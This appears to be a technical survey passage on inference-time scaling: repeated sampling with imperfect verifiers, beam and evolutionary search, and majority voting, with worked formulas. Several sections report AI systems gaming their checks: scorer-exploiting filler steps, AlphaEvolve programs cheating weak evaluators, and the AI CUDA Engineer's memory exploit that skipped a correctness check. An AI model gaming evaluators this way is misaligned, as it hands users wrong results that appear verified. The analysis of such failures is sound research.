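On SWE-bench Lite, a weaker model given 250 attempts per issue solved more issues than the best system of the time, which solved 43% in one attempt. On most tasks, the logarithm of coverage (the share of problems solved by at least one attempt) roughly followed a power law in the number of attempts.

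Coverage on MATH depends only on final answers, so the figure for the tiny Pythia model may include many lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions in which the much larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached the correct answer to a grade-school math problem, and found sound reasoning in 96.

But the user receives only one answer, so something has to pick it. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to pick the right answer by voting, with a reward model, and with a combination of the two. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%.

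Failures concentrate on the hardest problems, as they do on SRE-Bench. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, notes that the same Llama model almost never solves 44 of the 128 MATH problems, so coverage with ten attempts is only 61%.

### The ceiling from false acceptances

Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, t the chance that the check passes a correct answer, and f the chance that it passes a wrong one. An attempt is correct and passes with probability a = p·t. It is wrong and passes with probability b = (1−p)·f. Otherwise the check rejects it and the model tries again.

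The j-th attempt is the first to pass, and is correct, with probability (1−a−b)^(j−1)·a. Adding this up over all j gives the accuracy of the returned answer when there is no limit on attempts:

a / (a + b) = p·t / (p·t + (1−p)·f).

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the matching error rate, b/(a+b), and shows that the search takes 1/(a+b) attempts on average. With a limit of n attempts, Iyengar's formula for the chance of returning a correct answer is

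a/(a+b) · (1 − (1−a−b)^n).

The limit n appears only in the second factor, the chance that any attempt passes. Raising n makes the user more likely to get an answer, but it doesn't improve the accuracy of the answers that pass.

Suppose a model writes a correct program 5% of the time, and its test suite passes every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. The last column gives the coverage if the model made all n attempts.

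| Limit on attempts | Returns a correct answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 4.75% | 90.25% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 32.9% | 31.3% | 35.8% | 40.1% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 48.4% | 0.6% | 92.3% |
| None | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | 100% |

After 50 attempts, a model that is right 5% of the time has almost certainly written a correct program, but the user is nearly as likely to receive a wrong program as a correct one. A pass multiplies the odds that a program is correct by t/f, the pass rate for correct programs divided by the pass rate for wrong ones. Here t/f is 20, so a pass raises this model's odds from 1:19 to 20:19. With the same test suite, a model that is right half the time goes from 1:1 to 20:1, so 95% of its passing programs are correct. For the weaker model to reach 95%, the test suite would have to pass only about 0.28% of wrong programs.

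On any single problem, then, more attempts can't make the result less accurate, whereas with best-of-n they can. Accuracy levels off at the ceiling. The number of wrong answers that reach the user still rises, because many of them replace a report that no attempt was accepted.

A check that rejects some correct answers also lowers the ceiling, provided it passes some wrong ones. If the test suite above rejected half of all correct programs, the ceiling would drop from 51% to 34%. If f is zero, false rejections only increase the number of attempts needed.

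Trials with few attempts tend to hide the ceiling that false acceptances put on the success rate. Iyengar proves that over n attempts, false acceptances reduce the chance of success by at most n·f, where f is the rate at which the check accepts wrong answers. If the check passes one wrong answer in 1,000, the loss over ten attempts is at most one percentage point, which is small enough that the check looks perfect.

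Some verifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold for passing. A higher threshold usually lowers both t and f, so it raises the ceiling only if f falls by a larger factor than t. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) likewise finds that a sampling method's shortfall depends jointly on the model's coverage and how the verifier trades one kind of error for the other.

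### Weak unit tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises that other researchers had already extended with many more tests. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests as the standard for correctness. They collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from each model, then checked how many of the programs that passed the original tests also passed the extended ones.

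The original tests were often weak. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct. One HumanEval task is to return the positive numbers in a list. A program written by a model also rounded each number down to an integer, but it passed because the original tests contained only integers.

The accuracy of passing programs rose almost linearly with a model's single-attempt accuracy. For many of the weaker models, even passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so these models can't match GPT-4o however many times they retry.

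The SWE-bench result, where 250 attempts let a weaker model outperform stronger ones, doesn't necessarily contradict this. Brown and colleagues used the same tests to choose a program and to grade it, so a wrong program that passed counted as a success. They found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems have flaky tests, which can pass a program on one run and fail it on the next. Their results were similar without those problems, which rules out flaky tests as the main source of the gain, but not bugs that the tests don't check for. A developer fixing a new bug may also have no tests for the fix.

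Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs that pass because the tests have gaps. A simpler explanation is that, by the ceiling formula, a lower p reduces the accuracy of passing programs even if f is the same for every model. Iyengar finds that f rises with the ability of the model writing the code, which suggests that stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch. A stronger model's passing programs can still be more reliable, because it makes fewer mistakes. If a model is right 90% of the time and a fifth of its wrong programs pass, about 98% of its passing programs are correct.

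### When to stop if wrong answers are costly

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −c, and no answer is worth 0. Ignoring compute, another attempt has an expected value of a − c·b, where a is the probability that it gives a correct answer that passes and b is the probability that it gives a wrong answer that passes. This is positive only if more than c/(1+c) of passing answers are correct, which is 50% when c = 1 and 80% when c = 4. For the model that is right 5% of the time, retrying is barely worthwhile at c = 1 and harmful at c = 2.

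If a developer knew p, t and f for a problem, the best policy would be either to make no attempt or to keep sampling until something passed. A limit on the number of attempts makes sense because the developer doesn't know which problems are hard, and each rejection is evidence that the current one is.

Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model of how Llama 3.1 8B performs on HumanEval. They treat 58% of tasks as easy, meaning each attempt has an 87% chance of producing a correct program. They treat the rest as hard, with a 13% chance per attempt. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. These values give the following probabilities.

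| Attempt | Search ends here with a correct program | Search ends here with a wrong program | Share of passing programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 84% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 58% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 42% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 38% |

By the third attempt, nearly all the remaining tasks are hard, so most programs that pass from then on are wrong. The best limit is two attempts at c = 1 and one attempt at c = 4. At c = 10, it is best not to use the model at all.

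Stroebl and colleagues found much the same with real programs, using 200 samples per HumanEval task and averaging over 1,000 random orderings. At c = 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. With a high enough penalty for wrong answers, the best limit was zero. When the penalty was low, the best limit varied a good deal between models, and they could not explain why. The programs were short exercises with human-written tests, so the exact limits probably don't apply to a modern coding agent.

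Giving up early also helps when many problems share one budget. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) simulated a method that keeps working on a problem until an answer passes. At intermediate budgets, the method correctly solved more problems with a verifier that accepted some wrong answers than with a perfect one, because the false acceptances made it abandon hard problems sooner.

Developers who train a model on its own passing answers face a related difficulty. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that the share of passing answers that are wrong on a given problem doesn't depend on how many samples the developer draws. But heavy sampling adds answers to very hard problems that would otherwise have yielded none. Passing answers to those problems are the least likely to be correct, so the training data as a whole can get worse.

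### Learned verifiers and AI-written tests

OpenAI researchers had found several years earlier that extra samples eventually stopped helping. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced the GSM8K problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a fine-tuned GPT-3 model, labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer, and trained a second network, the verifier, to predict the label. Best-of-100 sampling with this verifier improved accuracy on new problems about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

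With 6-billion-parameter networks, accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a longer search eventually finds incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly. A fixed pass mark would have made accuracy level off on each problem, but they returned the top-scoring solution, which again selects for extreme scores. Most of the gain comes early. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) found that across 185 sets of scored answers, the median accuracy curve was within about 3 percentage points of its best value by 10 samples.

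An obvious remedy is to check each answer more than once. If two checks each pass 5% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, only 0.25% of wrong answers pass both. For the model that is right 5% of the time, this would raise the ceiling on accuracy from 51% to 95%.

Real verifiers make many of the same errors. In Iyengar's data, about a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. When judges share errors, a majority vote can even lower the ceiling. Suppose each call to a judge accepts a correct answer 90% of the time. Suppose also that a tenth of wrong answers are deceptive and are accepted 80% of the time, and that the judge always rejects the rest. Taking the majority of three calls raises the acceptance of correct answers from 90% to 97.2%, a factor of 1.08. It raises the acceptance of wrong answers from 8% to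 8.96%, a factor of 1.12, so a larger share of accepted answers is wrong. Iyengar found that real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

Iyengar therefore recommends labelling a small pilot sample and estimating the error rates from it before dividing the budget between attempts and checks. On new tasks, this method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best division in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

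Adding more tests may not help if the model that writes them shares the mistake. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied coding tasks with a false premise and counted how often the system chose a wrong program even though a correct one was among 64 candidates. Going from 5 to 30 AI-written tests hardly changed this rate on HumanEval+ and reduced it by at most about 3 points on MBPP.

AI-written verifiers can also reject correct answers. *VerifierBench* (2026) shows that language models commonly write verifiers that reject every answer, right or wrong. Verifiers that rejected every answer they saw accounted for 88% to 96% of each model's false rejections. In one batch, about a third of 222 verifiers did this. Retrying cannot get a correct answer past such a verifier. Stroebl and colleagues had regarded false rejections as a minor problem because the model can try again, and doubted whether a verifier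 would ever reject every correct answer in practice.

### Proof checkers

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Thomas Hales describes a formal proof as one that a computer has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A sound checker never accepts a false proof, so f = 0 and the ceiling is 100% for any model that can find a proof. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts, the checker rejects the other 999,999, which only waste computing time. More search therefore doesn't risk accepting an invalid proof, even if the search adapts to the checker's error messages.

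The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 depended on this. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a widely used proof checker. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. That was too long for anyone to referee in the usual way, but one day after the proof's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

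Even if the logic behind a proof checker is sound, the checker is a program and can have bugs. In 2026 AI models became good at finding such bugs, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in the number discovered in Lean's kernel, the small core that every proof must pass. A search that ran long enough could in principle exploit a kernel bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has seen no AI agent try this unless somebody asked it to, but the worry led him to write con-leche, a checker with a proof, assuming ordinary set theory, that it can't accept a false proof. According to the log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), all 175,187 modules of Alpöge's code compiled, and con-leche and another independent checker accepted the full proof, so a false proof would have had to get past Lean's kernel and both checkers.

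None of these programs can check whether the formal statement expresses what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The statement remains a proxy that people have to judge, and in this case they had a good basis for doing so. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published their work on a formal statement more than a year before the proof, as part of Lean's shared library, Mathlib. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

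It matters that the statement was fixed before the search began. Suppose instead that a model writes a new formal statement with each attempt, and 90% of these statements are correct. The model proves 1% of the correct statements but half of the faulty ones, because a misplaced condition has made them trivial. The checker then accepts a proof of a correct statement in 0.9% of attempts and a proof of a faulty one in 5%. Every accepted proof is valid, but only 15% prove the intended theorem, and more attempts won't improve that share.

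A reader can also mistake what a formal proof covers. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard warns in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that AI-written code needs several tests before anyone relies on it. Buzzard, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), counts about 38 of 290 theorems whose code doesn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

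## Step-by-step tree search and evolutionary search

Best-of-n and resampling score only complete answers, while stepwise search scores partial answers as the model writes them. This gives the scorer more influence. As *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) points out, it then affects both what the model writes and which answer the system returns.

### One round of each method

Some process reward models predict whether the latest step of a solution is correct, while others predict how likely the language model is to reach the right final answer from that point.

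*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes training a scorer of the second kind for mathematics problems. To label a step, the researchers had the model finish the solution many times from that step and estimated how often it reached the right answer. They had first trained a scorer on a public set of human step labels, but even best-of-n easily exploited it. They suspected that it transferred badly because GPT-4 had written the labelled solutions, while the solutions they needed to score came from Google's PaLM 2.

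With 16 candidates and a beam width of 4, one round of their beam search goes as follows:

1. The process reward model scores 16 partial solutions.
2. The system keeps the four with the highest scores and discards the other 12.
3. The model writes four different next steps for each survivor, which brings the total back to 16.

The rounds continue until the solutions are complete, with at most 40 rounds. The system then adds up the scores of solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

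Lookahead search changes only the scoring. Before a step is scored, the model generates up to k further steps, always choosing the most likely next token, and the score at the end of this preview becomes the step's score. The preview makes the estimate more accurate if the scorer is good, but it multiplies the computation by k + 1. Monte Carlo tree search, familiar from game-playing programs, is a more general method that adds random exploration.

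Blockwise best-of-k is simpler because it keeps a single path. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023), the model writes k continuations of a fixed length, such as 32 tokens. A scorer trained on partial text rates them, and the system keeps the highest-rated one and repeats from there. The user can start reading after the first block, whereas best-of-n has to finish every answer first.

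### Why selecting at every step is stronger

The chain rule for KL divergence splits the divergence of a whole response into contributions from its steps:

KL(whole response) = sum over steps of the average KL of that step, given the text before it.

In blockwise best-of-k, each step is a small best-of-k selection, so it contributes at most log k − (k−1)/k nats. Over m steps the limit is

m · (log k − (k−1)/k).

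The density ratios multiply in the same way. Each step can make its text at most k times as likely, so an answer built in m steps can become at most k^m times as likely.

| Method | Text generated, in full answers | Limit on KL (nats) | Limit on the density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 0.64 | 4 |
| Best-of-64 | 64 | 3.2 | 64 |
| Best-of-4 at each of 16 steps | 4 | 10.2 | 4.3 billion |

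The last two methods both score 64 candidates, but the stepwise one scores short pieces, so it generates only a sixteenth as much text. Best-of-n would need about 72,000 full answers to reach 10.2 nats. Beam search compounds similarly, and with 16 candidates and four continuations per survivor, the limit on the density ratio grows fourfold with every step after the first.

Best-of-n protects users from very rare exploits because it can make an answer at most n times as likely. Stepwise search can lose this protection. Suppose an exploit consists of 16 steps, each of which the model writes 42% of the time, so that the whole exploit appears in about one in a million answers. Best-of-64 returns it at most about 64 times in a million. If the scorer ranks the exploit's step first in every round, best-of-4 at each step selects that step 89% of the time and returns the complete exploit about 15%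 of the time. A flaw that the scorer rewards only in the last step gains far less, because selection at that step makes it at most 4 times as likely.

The actual divergence can be much smaller than the upper bounds in the table. When one continuation is nearly certain, as when the model copies out an equation, most of the k candidates are identical, so choosing among them changes little. An answer that ends early also goes through fewer rounds of selection.

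Experiments confirm that blockwise selection can optimize a score strongly even with small values of k. When Mudgal and colleagues rewarded length, blockwise selection with k = 6 produced about the same length and KL as best-of-50. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) tested almost exactly the arrangement in the table, with four candidates every 16 tokens of a 256-token response. The lowest of its several reward scores was higher than with best-of-16, which generates four times as much text. Because the method selected for these scores directly, the result measures the strength of the selection.

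Mudgal and colleagues tested answer quality on helpful and harmless dialogue by having a larger model compare the selected answers with ordinary ones. Blockwise selection improved substantially on the base model, but best-of-n had a higher win rate at the same KL. Scoring partial text is also harder. The two scorers trained for it agreed with human preferences on about 63% of finished answers, compared with 71% for the ordinary reward model. Smaller blocks generally gave a worse tradeoff between win rate and KL, but the KL figures for blockwise selection were the upper bound, not measurements. The bound may overstate the divergence more for short blocks, where identical candidates are more common.

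### Easy, medium and hard problems in 2024

Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-n on 500 competition problems from MATH, with budgets of up to 256 answers. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them unaided.

| Difficulty for the model | Effect of beam search |
|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 (easiest) | Accuracy fell as the budget grew, while best-of-n showed no such decline |
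| Levels 3 and 4 | Consistently better than best-of-n |
| Level 5 (hardest) | Little progress with any method |

Averaged over all difficulty levels, beam search did much better than best-of-n sampling at small compute budgets but often did worse at large ones. Lookahead search, the most powerful optimizer of the three, generally did worst for the same amount of compute.

In some outputs, the search exploited the scorer. One problem was to find how many "daps" equal 42 "baps", given two conversion rates. The solution reached the correct answer, 40, with a score of 0.92. It then continued with lines such as "And we're done!" and "And that is our final answer", which scored about 0.9 each, followed by empty steps. In other cases the search produced solutions of only one or two steps.

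A likely reason for the filler is that this scorer estimates the chance of a correct final answer, which stays high after a correct solution whatever the model adds. Filler therefore doesn't lower the score, and little in the score favors stopping. Here this only wasted computation, but the same insensitivity to content becomes harmful if a filler line outscores a necessary step. Snell and colleagues suggest that the scorer is already mostly right on easy problems, so stronger optimization mainly amplifies the irrelevant features it has learned. On medium problems the model seldom writes a correct solution by chance, so the scorer's guidance helps more than it harms.

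Choosing the method and its settings by each question's difficulty nearly matched best-of-n with a quarter of the computation, for example 16 answers instead of 64. This comparison excludes the computation used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per question in the experiment.

### Scorers that discard every good path

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) later examined how search loses correct solutions. Using 7-billion-parameter models, they compared beam search with the same number of independent attempts on coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution. The table gives the difference in percentage points for the DeepSeekMath model on MATH problems, with two kinds of step scorer.

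| Problems | Predicts final success: 1 solution | 32 solutions | Predicts step correctness: 1 solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search was better everywhere with one solution but worse everywhere with 32. With 32, the gap was mostly larger on harder problems, which are the ones search is supposed to help with. Search did worse there despite generating far more text, since beam search considered eight candidate steps for every path it kept.

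The scorer was the main cause. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches guided by the first kind of scorer, the model had written a partial solution that could still lead to the right answer, but the search discarded all such solutions at some step. Independent attempts don't have this problem because none are discarded before they finish. But coverage overstates how useful independent attempts are, since someone still has to find the correct solution among the 32. The comparison at one solution, where search did better, is more relevant to a user who receives only one answer.

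Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tried to calculate how wide a search should be. Suppose one of n candidate steps is correct, its quality exceeds that of the others by Δ, and every score has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. The luckiest of the n − 1 wrong candidates gains roughly σ·√(2 log(n−1)) from its error. Requiring Δ to exceed this gain limits the number of candidates to

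n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / (2σ²)).

The limit is between two and three candidates if Δ equals σ, 8 if Δ is 2σ, and 91 if Δ is 3σ, so a modestly better scorer allows a much wider search.

They tested beams of up to four paths, with up to 16 candidates per step, on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. When the score was perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to the language model, the widest beam lowered accuracy by 5.4 percentage points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral, and left Qwen's unchanged. Scoring with a trained process reward model instead raised accuracy by 6.2 points for Llama, 8.9 for Mistral and 3.4 for Qwen.

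The formula explains these losses less well than it seems to, because it assumes a single correct candidate however large n is, so the share of correct candidates shrinks as the search widens. If that share stays fixed, as it does when more samples come from the same model, normally distributed scoring errors with the same spread for every candidate never make choosing among more candidates less accurate. Perplexity therefore probably does something worse than add noise, such as favoring fluent but wrong steps. With the trained scorer, all three models were most accurate at four paths, although Mistral's accuracy dipped at three. The experiment stopped at four because each run at that width took about a week on one graphics processor.

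Beam search still helps when the scorer suits the task. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with a process reward model was about as accurate as the 32-billion-parameter version on three mathematics datasets.

### Backtracking to cancel the scorer's errors

Small scoring errors can accumulate over a long answer even when the search samples each step instead of taking the highest-scoring one. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows this with strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, where a string is valid if it contains no *c*. The goal is to sample every valid string with equal probability. Suppose the scorer overrates every partial string ending in *a* by 10%. Each letter is then *a* with probability 52.4% instead of 50%. The total variation distance from the correct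 distribution is about 0.06 with 10 letters and about 0.55 with 1,000, although the scorer's error at each step is the same.

Their remedy, VGB, lets the search delete steps as well as add them. From a partial answer, it chooses at random among these moves:

- **Add a step**, with a weight equal to the step's probability under π_ref times the score of the extended answer.
- **Delete the last step**, with a weight equal to the score of the current partial answer.

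If the scorer overrates a partial answer, the search is too likely to enter it but also too likely, by the same factor, to back out, so the errors cancel instead of multiplying. Backtracking also helps when a bad choice shows up in the score only one step later, because the search can still undo it.

The strongest guarantee requires scores for partial answers that are within a constant factor of the truth, and an exact score for finished answers. The finished answers then follow the intended distribution as closely as desired, and the computation required grows with about the cube of the answer's length, or the square with a refinement. If the final score is an imperfect proxy, backtracking can still stop errors from accumulating during the search, but it can't correct the errors in the final score.

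The experiments are small. When the task was to generate balanced strings of 32 brackets, no setting of blockwise best-of-n beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. When a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote test cases for a simple Python function, VGB came closer to the correct distribution of lengths than stepwise sampling without backtracking, and did about equally well on the types of data used. VGB generally needed more computation, and these tests don't show how it would perform on long mathematical arguments.

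### Evolutionary search over programs

Evolutionary search applies repeated selection to complete programs. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, starts with a simple program and an evaluator, which is a piece of code that runs a program and returns a score. Each generation has three steps:

1. The system picks some of the higher-scoring programs found so far.
2. A language model rewrites parts of them to produce new versions.
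3. The evaluator scores the new versions, and the best become parents of later ones.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions to most of them and improved on several. They usually evolved programs that search for a mathematical object, such as a dense packing of shapes. Each program might run for 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best object it finds. One call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of trials, each needing little compute.

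The limits on best-of-n and stepwise selection are a poor guide to how far such a search can go. The model sees earlier winners, so it no longer samples from the original distribution, and most of the trials don't involve the model at all. The search can also build an exploit gradually. If an exploit needs five edits, and each appears in 1% of rewrites, all five would appear together in only one of every 10 billion rewrites. But if each edit raises the score on its own, and the search builds on every improvement, about 500 rewrites are enough. The finished exploit then becomes a parent of later programs.

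Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" of this kind in their experiments. Some evaluators checked a condition that must hold everywhere, such as a function being positive, at only a finite set of points. A function can pass that check and still be negative between the points. Other evaluators relied on unreliable answers from cheap language models. The researchers concluded that evaluators need careful design. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which describes a similar system, likewise says that people must design an "unhackable" evaluator by hand and deal with its corner cases.

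When an evaluator can't fully verify a result, mathematicians can sometimes prove it afterwards. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve searched finite number systems for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The evaluator tested each construction on many large primes, but such tests can't establish that a construction works for all primes. Another Google system, Deep Think, derived a formula and a proof for some constructions, and in one case a third system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into Lean code. Where the proofs were too hard for AlphaProof, the mathematicians checked them by hand.

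Loopholes also appeared when other people used AlphaEvolve. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, observed experts at Google and found programs that got high scores by returning an unexpected type of data. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, so these programs had exploited it only through their output. The researchers added a test run before each full experiment, in which users inspect both the scores and the constructions, and a second AI agent that scans the setup for known exploits. Eleven outside mathematicians then used the new interface for more than 2,300 experiments. These checks catch familiar mistakes with little effort, but some flaws become visible only during a long search.

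The form of the score matters too. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) warns that without a smooth score that rewards partial progress, program search tends to stall or exploit loopholes. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues got better results with a score based on distances than they expected from counting contacts. A distance-based score is easier to improve step by step, but it also rewards cylinders that only come close, so the final arrangement still has to be checked to confirm that every pair touches.

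### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, presented the best-known case in February 2025. Its AI CUDA Engineer combined language models with evolutionary search to write faster kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics processors. The company announced speedups of 10 to 100 times, but outside users couldn't reproduce them. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, credits a Twitter user with examining the kernels and finding the flaw. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company admitted that the system had found a memory exploit that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases.

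KernelBench, a public set of kernel-writing tasks, had a similar weakness. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), its evaluator ran the correct reference kernel before the generated one, so a generated program could reuse the reference's results and return the right numbers very quickly without computing anything. Some tasks could be passed without the reference's results. One asked for mean(softmax(x)). The outputs of softmax always add up to 1, so their mean depends only on how many there are, and a program could return that constant and ignore the input.

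Sakana AI responded with a stricter benchmark that varies the test conditions. The company also uses language models to screen out incorrect kernels before running them. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), which describes the benchmark, shows kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) lists the methods behind these speedups, which include storing the outputs for particular inputs and relying on assumptions about a network's weights. It traces the failure to a missing test on input shapes that the search had not seen.

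*KernelBench v0.1*, from the benchmark's maintainers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, fixes many faulty tasks, adds more varied random inputs and compares claimed speeds with the limits of the hardware. For example, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and an Nvidia H100 can do at most about 990 trillion per second at the precision used, so any kernel that appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds must be fake or mistimed. A fake kernel that reports a slower time still passes this check, and the lab has found that new exploits, often harder to detect, appear after it patches the old ones. It recommends that people carefully inspect any high-scoring output, even if it passes every automated check.

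## Majority voting compared with reranking by a reward model

Best-of-n, tree search and evolutionary search can all return a bad answer because the scorer overrates it. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, avoids this problem because it uses no outside scorer. But voting returns the answer the model gives most often, whereas a good reward model can pick out a correct answer that the model seldom reaches.

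### How self-consistency works

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method for problems with a definite final answer:

1. Prompt the model with a few worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning before answering.
2. Sample n solutions independently.
3. Extract the final answer from each solution, ignore the reasoning, and return the most common answer.

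If the final answers are a₁, …, aₙ, the method returns the answer a that maximizes

number of votes for a = Σ 1(aᵢ = a),

where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if sample i reached a and 0 otherwise. The quantity it maximizes is agreement among the model's own samples. Wang and colleagues expected agreement to indicate correctness because different valid arguments lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones.

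Majority voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The baseline was a single solution generated greedily, by always choosing the most likely next token. The much weaker UL2-20B improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

### What more votes converge on

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one with probability p. A vote among an odd number n of samples is correct if more than half of them are, which has probability

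Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1−p)^(n−k), summed over all k above n/2.

If each of n = 5 independent samples is correct with probability p = 0.6, the probabilities of three, four and five correct votes are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the majority is correct about 68% of the time.

| Votes | p = 60% | p = 52% | p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 54% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 58% | 15% |
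| 101 | 98% | 66% | 2% |

As n grows, accuracy approaches 100% if p is above 50% and 0% if p is below it. The number of votes needed for a given accuracy grows with the inverse square of the distance between p and 50%. Reaching 95% accuracy takes about 65 votes at p = 60%, but about 1,700 at p = 52%.

With more than two possible answers, the correct one wins the vote in the long run if it is more likely than each of the others, even if its probability is below 50%. An answer with a probability of 30% wins with enough samples if the other 70% is spread evenly over 70 wrong answers, but loses if a single wrong answer has 40%. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves this from the law of large numbers, since each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability as the number of samples grows.

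As the number of votes increases, accuracy on a whole test approaches the share of questions on which the correct answer is the model's most likely one. That limit can be lower than the accuracy with a few votes. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of a set of two-answer questions and 45% of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy is 67.5% with one sample, 69.9% with five votes and 65.3% with 25, and it approaches 50% with more votes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy rose and then fell in this way. The curve resembles overoptimization of a reward model, but here accuracy falls because more votes identify the model's most likely answer more reliably, and on the harder half that answer is wrong.

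Voting also stays within a limited distance of the reference policy. If the most likely final answer has a probability of 40%, voting over unlimited samples raises it to 100%, a density ratio of 2.5 and a KL divergence of 0.92 nats over final answers. A mistake the model makes once in 100 attempts has essentially no chance of winning a large vote against that answer. If a reward model ranked the same mistake above everything else, best-of-100 would return it 63% of the time.

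A vote among only a few samples is noisy and can replace a correct greedy answer with a wrong one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Self-Consistency Hurts* for two families of models with about a billion parameters or fewer. Voting over five samples corrected a wrong greedy answer on 4% to 12.5% of problems and made a correct one wrong on 3% to 10.5%. It corrected more answers than it made wrong in seven of eight settings. In the eighth, it made 14 answers out of 200 wrong and corrected 8, a difference that could easily be chance. In most of the harmful cases, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes, so more votes might prevent some of these errors.

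### Voting, outcome scorers and process scorers in 2023

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI compared majority voting against reranking by each of two scorers on the same samples. They trained an outcome scorer to predict whether a solution's final answer is correct, and a process reward model on human labels for individual steps. The process model scores a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step is correct.

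| Test | Solutions per problem | Voting | Outcome scorer | Process scorer |
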